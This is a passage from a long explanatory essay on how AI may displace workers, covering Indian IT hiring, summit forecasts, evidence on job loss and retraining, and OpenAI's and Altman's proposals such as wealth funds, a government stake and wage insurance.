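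The five companies together employ more than a million people. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, told the newspaper that they were on course to add fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 over the full year, which he called the lowest in the past decade.

New college graduates, whom the industry calls "freshers", are doing better than one might expect from the American data. They make up 60 to 65 per cent of the net increase, by UnearthInsight's count. TCS hired about 24,000 in six months, and Infosys hired 8,000 towards its target of 20,000 for the year. Wipro had hired only 1,000, but planned to reach at least last year's 7,500 by March.

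People with five to twelve years' experience seem to be at greater risk. Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, said that in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support, companies were laying off more of these workers than they were hiring to replace them. One possible reason is that a fresher with an AI tool can now do much of what an experienced tester did, for a fraction of the pay. If so, freshers may be safe only while their pay stays low, and they will have five years' experience by 2031.

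### How much of this is due to AI

In Storyboard18's *TCS to ‘release with care’ mid-level staff* (2025), TCS's head of human resources attributes the company's 2025 layoffs to people who don't fit new roles. TCS did not give AI as the reason, though AI may have changed those roles. AI's effect on the layoffs can't be measured from this explanation.

Sharma blames AI directly for reducing routine work. She said that hiring in fields such as AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity was growing by about 16 per cent a year, while IT hiring overall had fallen by 3 per cent. She also said that people losing the old jobs may lack the skills for the new ones. Much the same happened to the American telephone operators, as the new work went mostly to other people.

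Vasu's figures suggest that weak demand is the main cause. He described the relation between headcount and revenue as "largely still linear", with staff numbers growing by 3 to 4 per cent and revenue by 2 to 4 per cent. Revenue isn't growing faster than headcount, as it should be if AI were letting these companies do the same work with far fewer people.

But AI can also reduce revenue. Suppose a client pays an Indian company for 100 programmers, and AI lets 80 do the work. If the client finds out, it will demand to pay for only 80. The company then loses a fifth of its revenue and needs a fifth fewer people. Revenue and headcount still fall together, even though AI caused both declines. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists such AI-led price pressure alongside economic uncertainty and geopolitical volatility. Analysts now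 expect demand to recover only in the financial year ending in March 2028, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026).

Meanwhile, the companies have stayed very profitable. TCS kept an operating margin of 24 per cent and Infosys 21 per cent in the September quarter, partly through AI-led productivity, as Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*. So far, clients and shareholders seem to be benefiting more than employees.

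### Forecasts at the summit

The bleakest forecast at the summit came from the American venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, whose firm invested early in OpenAI. Two days before the keynote, he said IT services and business process outsourcing could "almost completely disappear" within five years, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He thought outsourcing might be gone by 2030.

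The industry is recruiting tens of thousands of graduates in 2026, which suggests that its managers don't expect it to be gone by 2030, though they could be wrong. Large companies sign contracts for several years and are slow to replace suppliers who know their systems, so a steep fall could still come later. Khosla has a financial interest in AI succeeding, but he would also lose credibility if the industry were thriving in 2030.

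Vishal Sikka, a former head of Infosys who founded the AI company Vianai, gave examples that seem to support Khosla. In one, reported by The Core, he described a developer who used AI to rebuild a large public service alone in 14 days, when the original had taken 15 people nine months. But Sikka did not conclude that programmers were finished. He said that people who know what they are doing with AI are "astonishingly effective", and that models still make things up and understand too little about the real world for most companies to rely on them.

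Somebody has to close this gap between what AI can do and what companies have adopted, and Indian IT companies are well placed to do this work because they know their clients' systems. TCS already reports AI revenue of $3.1 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026), roughly a tenth of its total. However, companies define AI revenue differently, and some of it may be existing work relabeled as AI. The work is also temporary in a sense, because the gap shrinks as models become more reliable.

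Anthropic's Dario Amodei also told the summit that adoption was slow. He said the economic effect could be much greater than it is now even if the technology stopped improving. So an Indian tester can keep a job for several years after a machine becomes able to do it, and then lose it without any new breakthrough. Amodei expected AI to speed up growth in poorer countries, but warned of "a time of disruption" because the change is happening so fast.

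Indian executives mostly talked about moving to more valuable work. Roshni Nadar Malhotra, who chairs HCLTech, said India must move from growth led by scale to value led by intellectual property, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). This is good advice for a company but could help or hurt its staff, because a company that sells programmers' time needs more programmers to earn more, while one that owns a successful product can sell another copy without hiring anyone.

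### The government's two futures

NITI Aayog expects India to have either 6 million or 10 million technology jobs in 2031, depending on how it responds to AI. Customer-service jobs could fall to 1.8 million or rise to 3.1 million. The think tank prepared these estimates with the Boston Consulting Group and the industry body NASSCOM. Its expert council included executives from Infosys, Tech Mahindra and IBM, but nobody from a union.

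The range comes largely from two assumptions. NITI Aayog expects IT services revenue to grow by 3 to 9 per cent a year, and the price charged per full-time worker to rise by 5 to 8 per cent. Headcount grows only if revenue grows faster than the price per worker. With 9 per cent revenue growth and a 5 per cent rise in price, the 7.75 million jobs in 2023 would grow to about 10.5 million after eight years. With 3 per cent revenue growth and a 6 per cent rise in price, they would shrink to about 6.2 million.

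Vasu's estimate of 2 to 4 per cent revenue growth at the largest companies is close to NITI Aayog's pessimistic case. Headcount at these companies has held up because revenue per worker has hardly risen, contrary to what NITI Aayog expected.

NITI Aayog wants an "India AI Talent Mission" to teach AI in schools and universities, attract foreign experts and retrain current workers. Training would help individuals, but the optimistic case depends on foreign demand for Indian services, which training alone can't raise.

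One of the think tank's own examples shows how difficult retraining may be. It describes Aman, a support agent in Chennai who handles the simplest requests, known as level 1. The think tank concludes that AI can already replace him but that he could move up to level 2 or 3. A year later, Sharma listed level 2 support among the areas where layoffs exceed replacement hiring, so Aman might have lost a level 2 job soon after training for it.

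### Where new work might come from

India's history partly supports Altman's claim. SBI Research (2026), part of the State Bank of India, reports that agriculture's share of the workforce fell from 66 per cent in 1987–88 to 43 per cent in 2025. Hundreds of millions of people now work outside farming, and many of their jobs would have been hard to imagine in 1987.

Most of the workers who left farming didn't go into factories or large offices. Industry's share of employment rose only from 11.8 to 13.1 per cent, and the rest of the shift was into services, which in these figures include construction. Non-farm businesses with fewer than ten workers now employ 38.4 per cent of the workforce. Together with agriculture, they account for more than four in five workers. India has been much better at creating new kinds of work than at creating secure, well-paid jobs.

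Someone who loses an office job and becomes self-employed could earn less. Salaried women earned an average of ₹18,353 a month in 2025, while self-employed women earned ₹6,374. For men, the figures were ₹24,217 (less than $300) and ₹17,914. Self-employed women work fewer hours on average, and a displaced programmer would probably earn more than a typical street vendor. Still, people in India often start a business because they can't find a job.

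Some sources of better work exist. Foreign companies such as Walmart and Goldman Sachs have set up their own offices in India, known as global capability centres, and about 70 per cent of new ones list AI among their three most important skills. NITI Aayog also expects software that translates speech or changes accents to bring more call-centre work to India. It may, but the same software would let employers send the calls to any country with cheaper workers, and voicebots may soon answer many of them.

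Low wages also give Indian workers some protection from automation. An AI engineer that costs $6 an hour is very cheap by American standards, but an average Indian salary is well under $2 an hour. A small company in Nagpur may keep a clerk long after one in Chicago has automated the job. This helps people who work for Indian customers but does much less for the export industry, whose clients moved work to India because labor there was cheap and will move it again if a machine is cheaper.

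Altman's premise that human wants have no limit is, if anything, more convincing in India than in California, because so many people still lack good housing, schooling and medical care, mostly because they can't pay anyone to provide them. Khosla proposed AI tutors, doctors and farming advisers for the poorer half of the population. These could improve millions of lives, and a farmer with healthier crops might spend the extra income on other people's work. But that growth would come from cheap machines, and it would take time to create jobs for the graduates whom the outsourcing industry no longer needs.

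### Who owns the systems

If an American bank replaces an Indian support team with an OpenAI product, most of the money that went to Indian wages stays in the United States, as savings for the bank or revenue for OpenAI. The American government could tax those gains and spend the proceeds on displaced Americans. India would lose the wages and gain little power to tax the companies that benefit. This may be the biggest difference in what Altman's promise means for American and Indian workers.

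Mukesh Ambani, chairman of Reliance Industries, said at the summit that "India cannot afford to rent intelligence". Reliance plans its own large data centres, and Tata will rent capacity to OpenAI. Indian companies would earn something from AI this way, but a data centre employs few people once it is built, and a company can own one without owning the models it runs. If Ambani succeeds, the profits will go to Reliance's shareholders, so Indian workers would still depend on what their government does with the tax it collects.

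Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, thought users could escape this problem. In a talk on 20 February, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Powering AI Global Leaders Session AI Impact Summit India* (2026), he said AI lets people "own" their labour and make money from it instead of selling it. He noted that most Indian users pay nothing and that a subscription costs about $4 a month. He said the heaviest users of AI produce seven times as much economic value as others.

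A tailor who uses ChatGPT to find customers and write to suppliers gains some independence, but she doesn't own the tool, and OpenAI can change its price or withdraw it. The sevenfold figure may partly reflect who the heavy users are, since ambitious and well-educated people would probably produce more anyway. In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) argue that promises about AI and workforces remain unsubstantiated. They warn that wider access may only hand out "the terminals and the data extraction facilities of a centralized authority".

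### Whether small businesses could make up the loss

Small gains in earnings could add up because so many Indians work in small businesses. Suppose, hypothetically, that India loses 2 million technology jobs that pay ₹60,000 a month. The lost wages would total ₹120 billion a month. About 237 million people work in non-farm businesses with fewer than ten workers. If they earn an average of ₹15,000 a month, also an assumption, a 3.4 per cent rise in their earnings would replace the lost wages. A shop that wastes less stock, or a workshop that wins a few more orders, could plausibly raise earnings by that much.

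The offset is harder to achieve than the calculation suggests. If AI helps one tea stall attract customers from the stall across the road, their combined income doesn't rise. Software exports also bring in foreign money that India needs to pay for imported oil and machinery, and better bookkeeping in a local shop doesn't replace that money. Small businesses would have to produce more, or sell abroad, for the country as a whole to gain. There is little evidence yet on how much Indian small businesses earn from using AI, and the number of ChatGPT users doesn't measure this.

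Even if the gains fully offset the losses, they would go to different people. An extra ₹510 a month for each of 237 million workers would do a lot of good, and most of them are poorer than the programmers. But it wouldn't pay the home loan of a 35-year-old tester in Pune who lost her job, and even if local shops did slightly better, she might still not find work that uses her skills.

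## Who pays for the transition, and what OpenAI has proposed

Altman told his audience in New Delhi that people would need "agency and power" as well as tools and wealth, but he proposed no measures to help people who lose their jobs. In Digital Watch's transcript, the only new institution he suggested was an international body to coordinate AI, like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Elsewhere, Altman and OpenAI have put forward several plans, from a tax on companies and land in 2021 to a public stake in AI companies in 2026. The largest would give every American a share of what AI earns. But people who lose their jobs would lose far more than a small share would pay them, and most of the plans are still proposals.

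### What a lost job costs

Economists usually start from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. The paper uses Pennsylvania records from the 1970s and 1980s to follow people who had spent at least six years with an employer and then left while it was cutting much of its workforce. It concentrates on mass layoffs because an employer who dismisses one person may have picked a weak worker, who would have earned less later anyway. This is a less likely explanation for lower earnings when hundreds of people leave at once.

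More than five years later, these workers were still earning about 25 per cent less than if they had kept their jobs. For a bookkeeper on $60,000, that is $15,000 a year. Age and sex made little difference, and the losses were large even for people who found new jobs in similar firms.

In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) added up the earnings American men lost over twenty years after mass layoffs, counting later losses for less than earlier ones. Men laid off when unemployment was below 6 per cent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings, and those laid off when it was above 8 per cent lost 2.8 years' earnings. For a man earning $60,000 a year, those losses would be $84,000 and $168,000.

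Losing a job can harm workers' health as well as their finances. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter found that long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50 to 100 per cent more likely to die in the year after a layoff than they would otherwise have been. The increase was smaller in later years, but if it persisted, a man who lost his job at 40 would die a year or more earlier.

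Most of this evidence comes from factory workers and bad recessions, so a programmer with savings may do better. But workers displaced by AI may also do worse. After an ordinary layoff, a bookkeeper can look for another bookkeeping job. If AI has made bookkeeping cheap everywhere, she loses the value of her occupation as well as her job.

These studies don't cover the young people whom employers aren't hiring. The nearest evidence is about graduates who start work in a recession. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who did so earned about 9 per cent less at first and took ten years to catch up. They caught up because the recession ended and employers began hiring again, which graduates can't count on if AI is the reason employers aren't hiring.

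### What retraining achieves

In a 2005 paper on displaced workers in Washington State, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan also estimated that a year of community college classes raised long-term earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women. Technical, mathematics and science courses raised earnings by 14 per cent for men and 29 per cent for women, while other courses did little or nothing.

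If the bookkeeper now earns $45,000, a 13 per cent rise is worth nearly $6,000 a year, or about two fifths of what she lost. That is a good return on a year of study, but she would still earn much less than before. The best courses taught technical knowledge that AI is now good at, so the estimates may be too high for someone who enrols today.

Benjamin Hyman (2018) found something similar in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme that offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to Americans who lost jobs to foreign competition. Some officials deciding applications were more lenient than others, so similar workers got different decisions partly by luck. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their annual advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade.

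A randomised evaluation of the main federal job programmes by Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) found that help from an employment counsellor raised people's earnings, but that offering money for training on top of this had no clear benefit within 30 months. Courses designed around particular industries did better in the trials that Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, raising earnings by between a tenth and a third. But these courses were for low-paid workers, and the organisers screened applicants for ability and motivation.

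Retraining helps some people but seldom restores what a long-serving worker has lost. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, a post for OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation, Siddarth and Zaremba wrote that traditional programmes have "mixed evidence" and that help for workers will probably have to be broader.

### Altman's 2021 plan

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in cash. The fund would then pay every adult citizen an equal amount in money and shares.

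Altman estimated that American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in value within ten years, but that the tax would make them worth 15 per cent less than they would be without it. That leaves $136 trillion, and a 2.5 per cent tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year. Divided among 250 million adults, this comes to about $13,600 each, close to the $13,500 he gave in the essay.

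This is the only one of his proposals that comes close to matching the bookkeeper's loss. It is also the clearest about who pays, since shareholders and landowners would bear the whole cost. But it would take ten years to reach that level, and Congress would have to pass an enormous new tax. A retired couple whose only wealth is a house in an expensive city would owe a large tax bill every year.

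Altman has since suggested giving people computing power instead. On the *All-In* podcast in 2024, he wondered whether everyone might get a share of a future model's capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. A displaced worker could pay rent with her share only by selling it or using it to make money. If computing becomes as cheap as OpenAI hopes, the share won't sell for much.

### The cash experiment

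Altman also helped fund one of the largest American trials of cash payments to individuals. He gave $14 million of the roughly $60 million that OpenResearch, a non-profit he had started, raised for it. From late 2020 to late 2023, the researchers gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month with no conditions, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. They assigned participants to the two groups at random. All were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes, with an average household income of about $30,000 before the trial.

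Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported the first results on work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). People who received $1,000 a month worked a little over an hour less each week than the control group and earned about $1,500 a year less. But they received $11,400 a year more from the researchers, so they were still nearly $10,000 better off. They spent much of the money on food, rent and transport. A companion study found that they felt less stressed and had less trouble affording food in the first year, but these gains soon faded.

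The results suggest that people wouldn't stop working if the government sent them cheques. They offer less support for Altman's promise of better things to do. Three years of extra money gave people more choice about which work to accept, but the researchers found no clear improvement, on average, in the quality of their jobs.

The trial also didn't test payments as a response to displacement, because most participants had not recently lost a well-paid job. It was too small to affect prices or wages in their towns. Paying $12,000 a year to 250 million adults would cost $3 trillion a year, which is why Altman's 2021 plan required such a large tax.

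### The April 2026 paper

On 6 April 2026, less than a month after telling investors that nobody knew what to do, OpenAI published a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's newsletter summarised the proposals in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. About half of the proposals concern the economy, and most of the rest concern safety and oversight.

OpenAI's best-known idea is a public wealth fund, a national investment fund through which all citizens would share in the growth that AI brings. OpenAI also wants to shift taxes towards capital and AI-driven gains, because governments that rely on taxing wages will lose revenue if wages fall. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) described this tax proposal as a call for robot taxes.

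Another idea is to turn productivity gains into better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* highlighted the 32-hour week. Suppose AI makes each of a company's 100 employees 25 per cent more productive. If the company needs no extra output, it can dismiss 20 people, or it can keep all 100 and cut their week from 40 hours to 32. Nobody loses a job with the shorter week, but if weekly pay stays the same, the employer saves nothing on wages. Most employers would choose the shorter week only if a law, a union or a staff shortage made them. It also wouldn't help people the company had already dismissed.

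Two of OpenAI's lesser-known proposals would help displaced workers more directly. Portable benefits would let people keep their health insurance and pension plans when they leave an employer, which matters a great deal in the United States, where many families get health insurance through a job. "Adaptive safety nets" would automatically expand cash aid, training and wage insurance when disruption from AI passes a set threshold.

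An automatic trigger would avoid waiting for Congress to act in a crisis. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and one based on national unemployment would have missed the fall in hiring of young people. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether AI is likely to automate them, reorganise them, make them grow or leave them mostly unchanged. A government could use these categories to set narrower triggers for the occupations at greatest risk, though it would still have to separate AI's effect from other causes.

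OpenAI also wants more jobs in care, education and community services, and direct support for caregivers. The proposal fits Altman's belief that people care about other people, but it would require a lot of public money.

### From a wealth fund to a government stake

The wealth fund has advanced further than the other ideas, at least in discussion. Altman had privately promoted a government stake in AI companies since early 2025. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much bigger version, a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that the fund would have voting rights and board seats as well as dividends. Days later, President Trump said that a partnership between the companies and the public would be "a beautiful thing".

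The industry preferred to give up a stake of between 1 and 5 per cent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). By July OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, and Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to do the same. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued the OpenAI stake at $42.6 billion. The proposal is modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. The talks were at an early stage, no other company had said it would take part, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

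Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* emphasised that donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing at the start. OpenAI's other shareholders would pay by owning less of the company. But the public wouldn't get much. Sanders's office valued his fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year, which implies an annual payout of about 5 per cent. At that rate, OpenAI's donated shares would pay each American about $6 a year. If all the companies covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 per cent of their shares, the dividend would be about $100 a year.

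Even this works only if there is money to pay out. Lichtenberg cited internal OpenAI projections of a $14 billion loss in 2026, and a company that loses money rarely pays dividends. The fund could sell shares instead, but then the public would gain less from any later boom.

The two plans also differ in how much power they would give people. Half the votes in an AI company would let the public's representatives decide how fast it releases products that replace workers, while five per cent would be too few to control that decision. But Sanders's version would give that power to whoever runs the fund, and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that most people in a July survey supported making the companies hand over half their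 stock.

### The foundation's billion dollars

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged in March 2026 to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, divided the money among life sciences, jobs and the economy, resilience to AI's dangers, and community programmes. He gave no separate figure for jobs, though the headline on *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026) gives the impression that all of the money was for people whose jobs AI will destroy.

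In May, Siddarth and Zaremba announced an initial $250 million for economic work. The money will fund better measurement of AI's effects, help with near-term disruption, and the design of new ways to share wealth. They mentioned expanded wage insurance and support during a job search, and expected to announce the first projects later in the year.

The foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion when the company reorganised in October 2025, so $250 million is about 0.2 per cent of it. The stake is in shares, not cash, and giving money away badly would help nobody. But the sum is small relative to the problem. If all of it went to displaced workers, it would cover a $15,000 loss for fewer than 17,000 people for one year.

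In October the OpenAI Foundation awarded $50 million to 163 American non-profits that provide community services, arts or local journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes an earlier round of the same size. These grants are the clearest spending so far. Some of the groups may help people who have lost jobs, but that isn't the money's main purpose.

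The foundation also supports RAISE US, the non-profit behind the report on missing white-collar jobs. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reported that RAISE US has more than $500 million for education and training, from backers including Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. It is starting with pilot programmes in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. If training cost $10,000 a person, $500 million could train 50,000 people. This is probably the closest OpenAI's money has come to helping displaced workers directly. The evidence on retraining suggests the results will depend heavily on which courses the states choose.

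### Whether the April paper is a cover

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, criticized the April paper most harshly. He wrote that its ideas would require fundamental changes to society and would not "just emerge as an organic alternative" to regulation. Read that way, he said, the paper is public relations that provides "cover for regulatory nihilism". *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) includes his response and several others.

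Leicht argues that a company can oppose modest laws that might pass while praising ambitious ones that won't. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, gave some evidence for this. He liked the paper's proposals on auditing and incident reporting, but pointed out that a political fund called Leading the Future had attacked Alex Bores, the New York politician behind a law on AI safety and transparency. The fund's biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Calvin hoped OpenAI would stop attacking people who promote the policies it now endorses.

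Soribel Feliz, a former adviser to the US Senate, said senators had heard nearly all of these ideas in 2023 and that "real mechanisms to achieve them" were missing. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously but noted that OpenAI has more at stake in this debate than anyone.

OpenAI had anticipated part of this, calling the ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory" and inviting others to challenge them. It offered research grants of up to $100,000, and by 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and was still choosing whom to fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* defended the paper as more visionary than anything governments had produced. That may be true, but it is a low standard, and OpenAI, which is worth $852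 billion, can do more than start a discussion.

Leicht said OpenAI could prove him wrong by putting its lobbying skills behind its own agenda. Altman has done roughly that for the wealth fund, raising it with the president, two cabinet members and Sanders, which counts against the charge that he never meant any of it. But the fund is also the proposal most likely to benefit OpenAI. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) pointed out that a government that owns shares in AI companies has a financial reason to help them grow. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggested that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. There is much less evidence that Altman has pressed senators for wage insurance or stronger unions, which would not give OpenAI that protection.

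### What would help a worker displaced this year

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference between their old and new wages when they take a lower-paid job. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, American workers aged 50 or over could get half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total. If the bookkeeper were old enough and took a job at $45,000, she would receive $5,000 a year, a third of her loss.

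| Plan | What the bookkeeper would get | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of OpenAI in a public fund | About $6 a year | OpenAI's shareholders |
| 5 per cent of all the large AI companies | About $100 a year | Their shareholders |
| Sanders's 50 per cent | $1,000 a year | Their shareholders |
| Altman's 2021 fund | About $13,500 a year, after ten years | Shareholders and landowners |
| Wage insurance on the old federal terms | $5,000 a year for two years | Taxpayers |

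The universal plans pay her so little mainly because they also pay everyone who hasn't lost a job. At a 5 per cent payout, OpenAI's $42.6 billion stake would produce about $2.1 billion a year. That is $6 for each American, or $15,000 for each of 140,000 displaced workers. But a fund limited to people displaced by AI would have to identify them, and employers often don't know or won't say whether a job was lost to AI. Wage insurance for everyone who loses a long-held job doesn't depend on the cause, but it costs more.

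In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just above and below the old programme's age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years. The government recovered the cost through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. A randomised trial in Canada in the 1990s found a much smaller effect, so the policy may not always pay for itself. It also offers nothing to people who can't find a job, or to graduates who have no previous wage to insure. The American programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, and because it covered only jobs lost to trade, it would not have helped someone replaced by software.

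*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxes labour at more than 25 per cent and equipment and software at about 5 per cent. An employer can therefore save money by replacing a person with a machine that is no more productive. Raising taxes on capital would reduce that incentive and could pay for wage insurance. A tax on computing would go further by making AI labour more expensive. In the earlier example of home visits, where a GPU-hour costs $2, a tax of $2 per GPU-hour would raise the most a worker could earn from $1 an hour to $2. But it would also double the price of everything the GPU produces, and companies might move their computing abroad. Neither tax would help the bookkeeper unless the government spent the revenue on people like her.

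Collective bargaining works best before anyone loses a job. After a strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract under which studios can't credit AI as a writer or force writers to use it. OpenAI's proposal for "worker voice" is weaker, since it would give workers formal input into how employers use AI, but employers could still go ahead over their objections. Few American workers could win a contract like the screenwriters' soon, because only about 6 per cent of those in the private sector belong to a union.

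Unions can also help after a layoff. In Sweden, unions and employers run job security councils, which employers fund through a small charge on their payrolls. The councils give laid-off workers counselling, training and sometimes extra income, and this help often starts during the notice period. The OECD, a research organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in 2015 that about 85 per cent of laid-off workers in Sweden found work within a year, more than in any other country it compared. Sweden has other advantages, so the result isn't due to the councils alone.

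Slower deployment would come too late for her, though it could spare other people. If 3 per cent of an occupation's workers retire each year and nobody replaces them, it shrinks by about a quarter in ten years without layoffs. The burden then falls on young people who would have entered it, and on customers who wait longer for cheaper services. Slowing down gives governments time, which helps only if they use it to build something like the Swedish councils or a wage-insurance scheme. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which the Washington Center for Equitable Growth published in November 2026, argues for starting now, because uncertainty about AI "is no excuse for failing to enact policies that can assist workers today".

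These proposals are almost entirely about Americans. Neither Altman's 2021 fund nor the stake he discussed in Washington would pay a dividend to anyone in India, where he made his promise. Siddarth and Zaremba do want to fund research on how AI can help people in poorer countries, which they call especially urgent.
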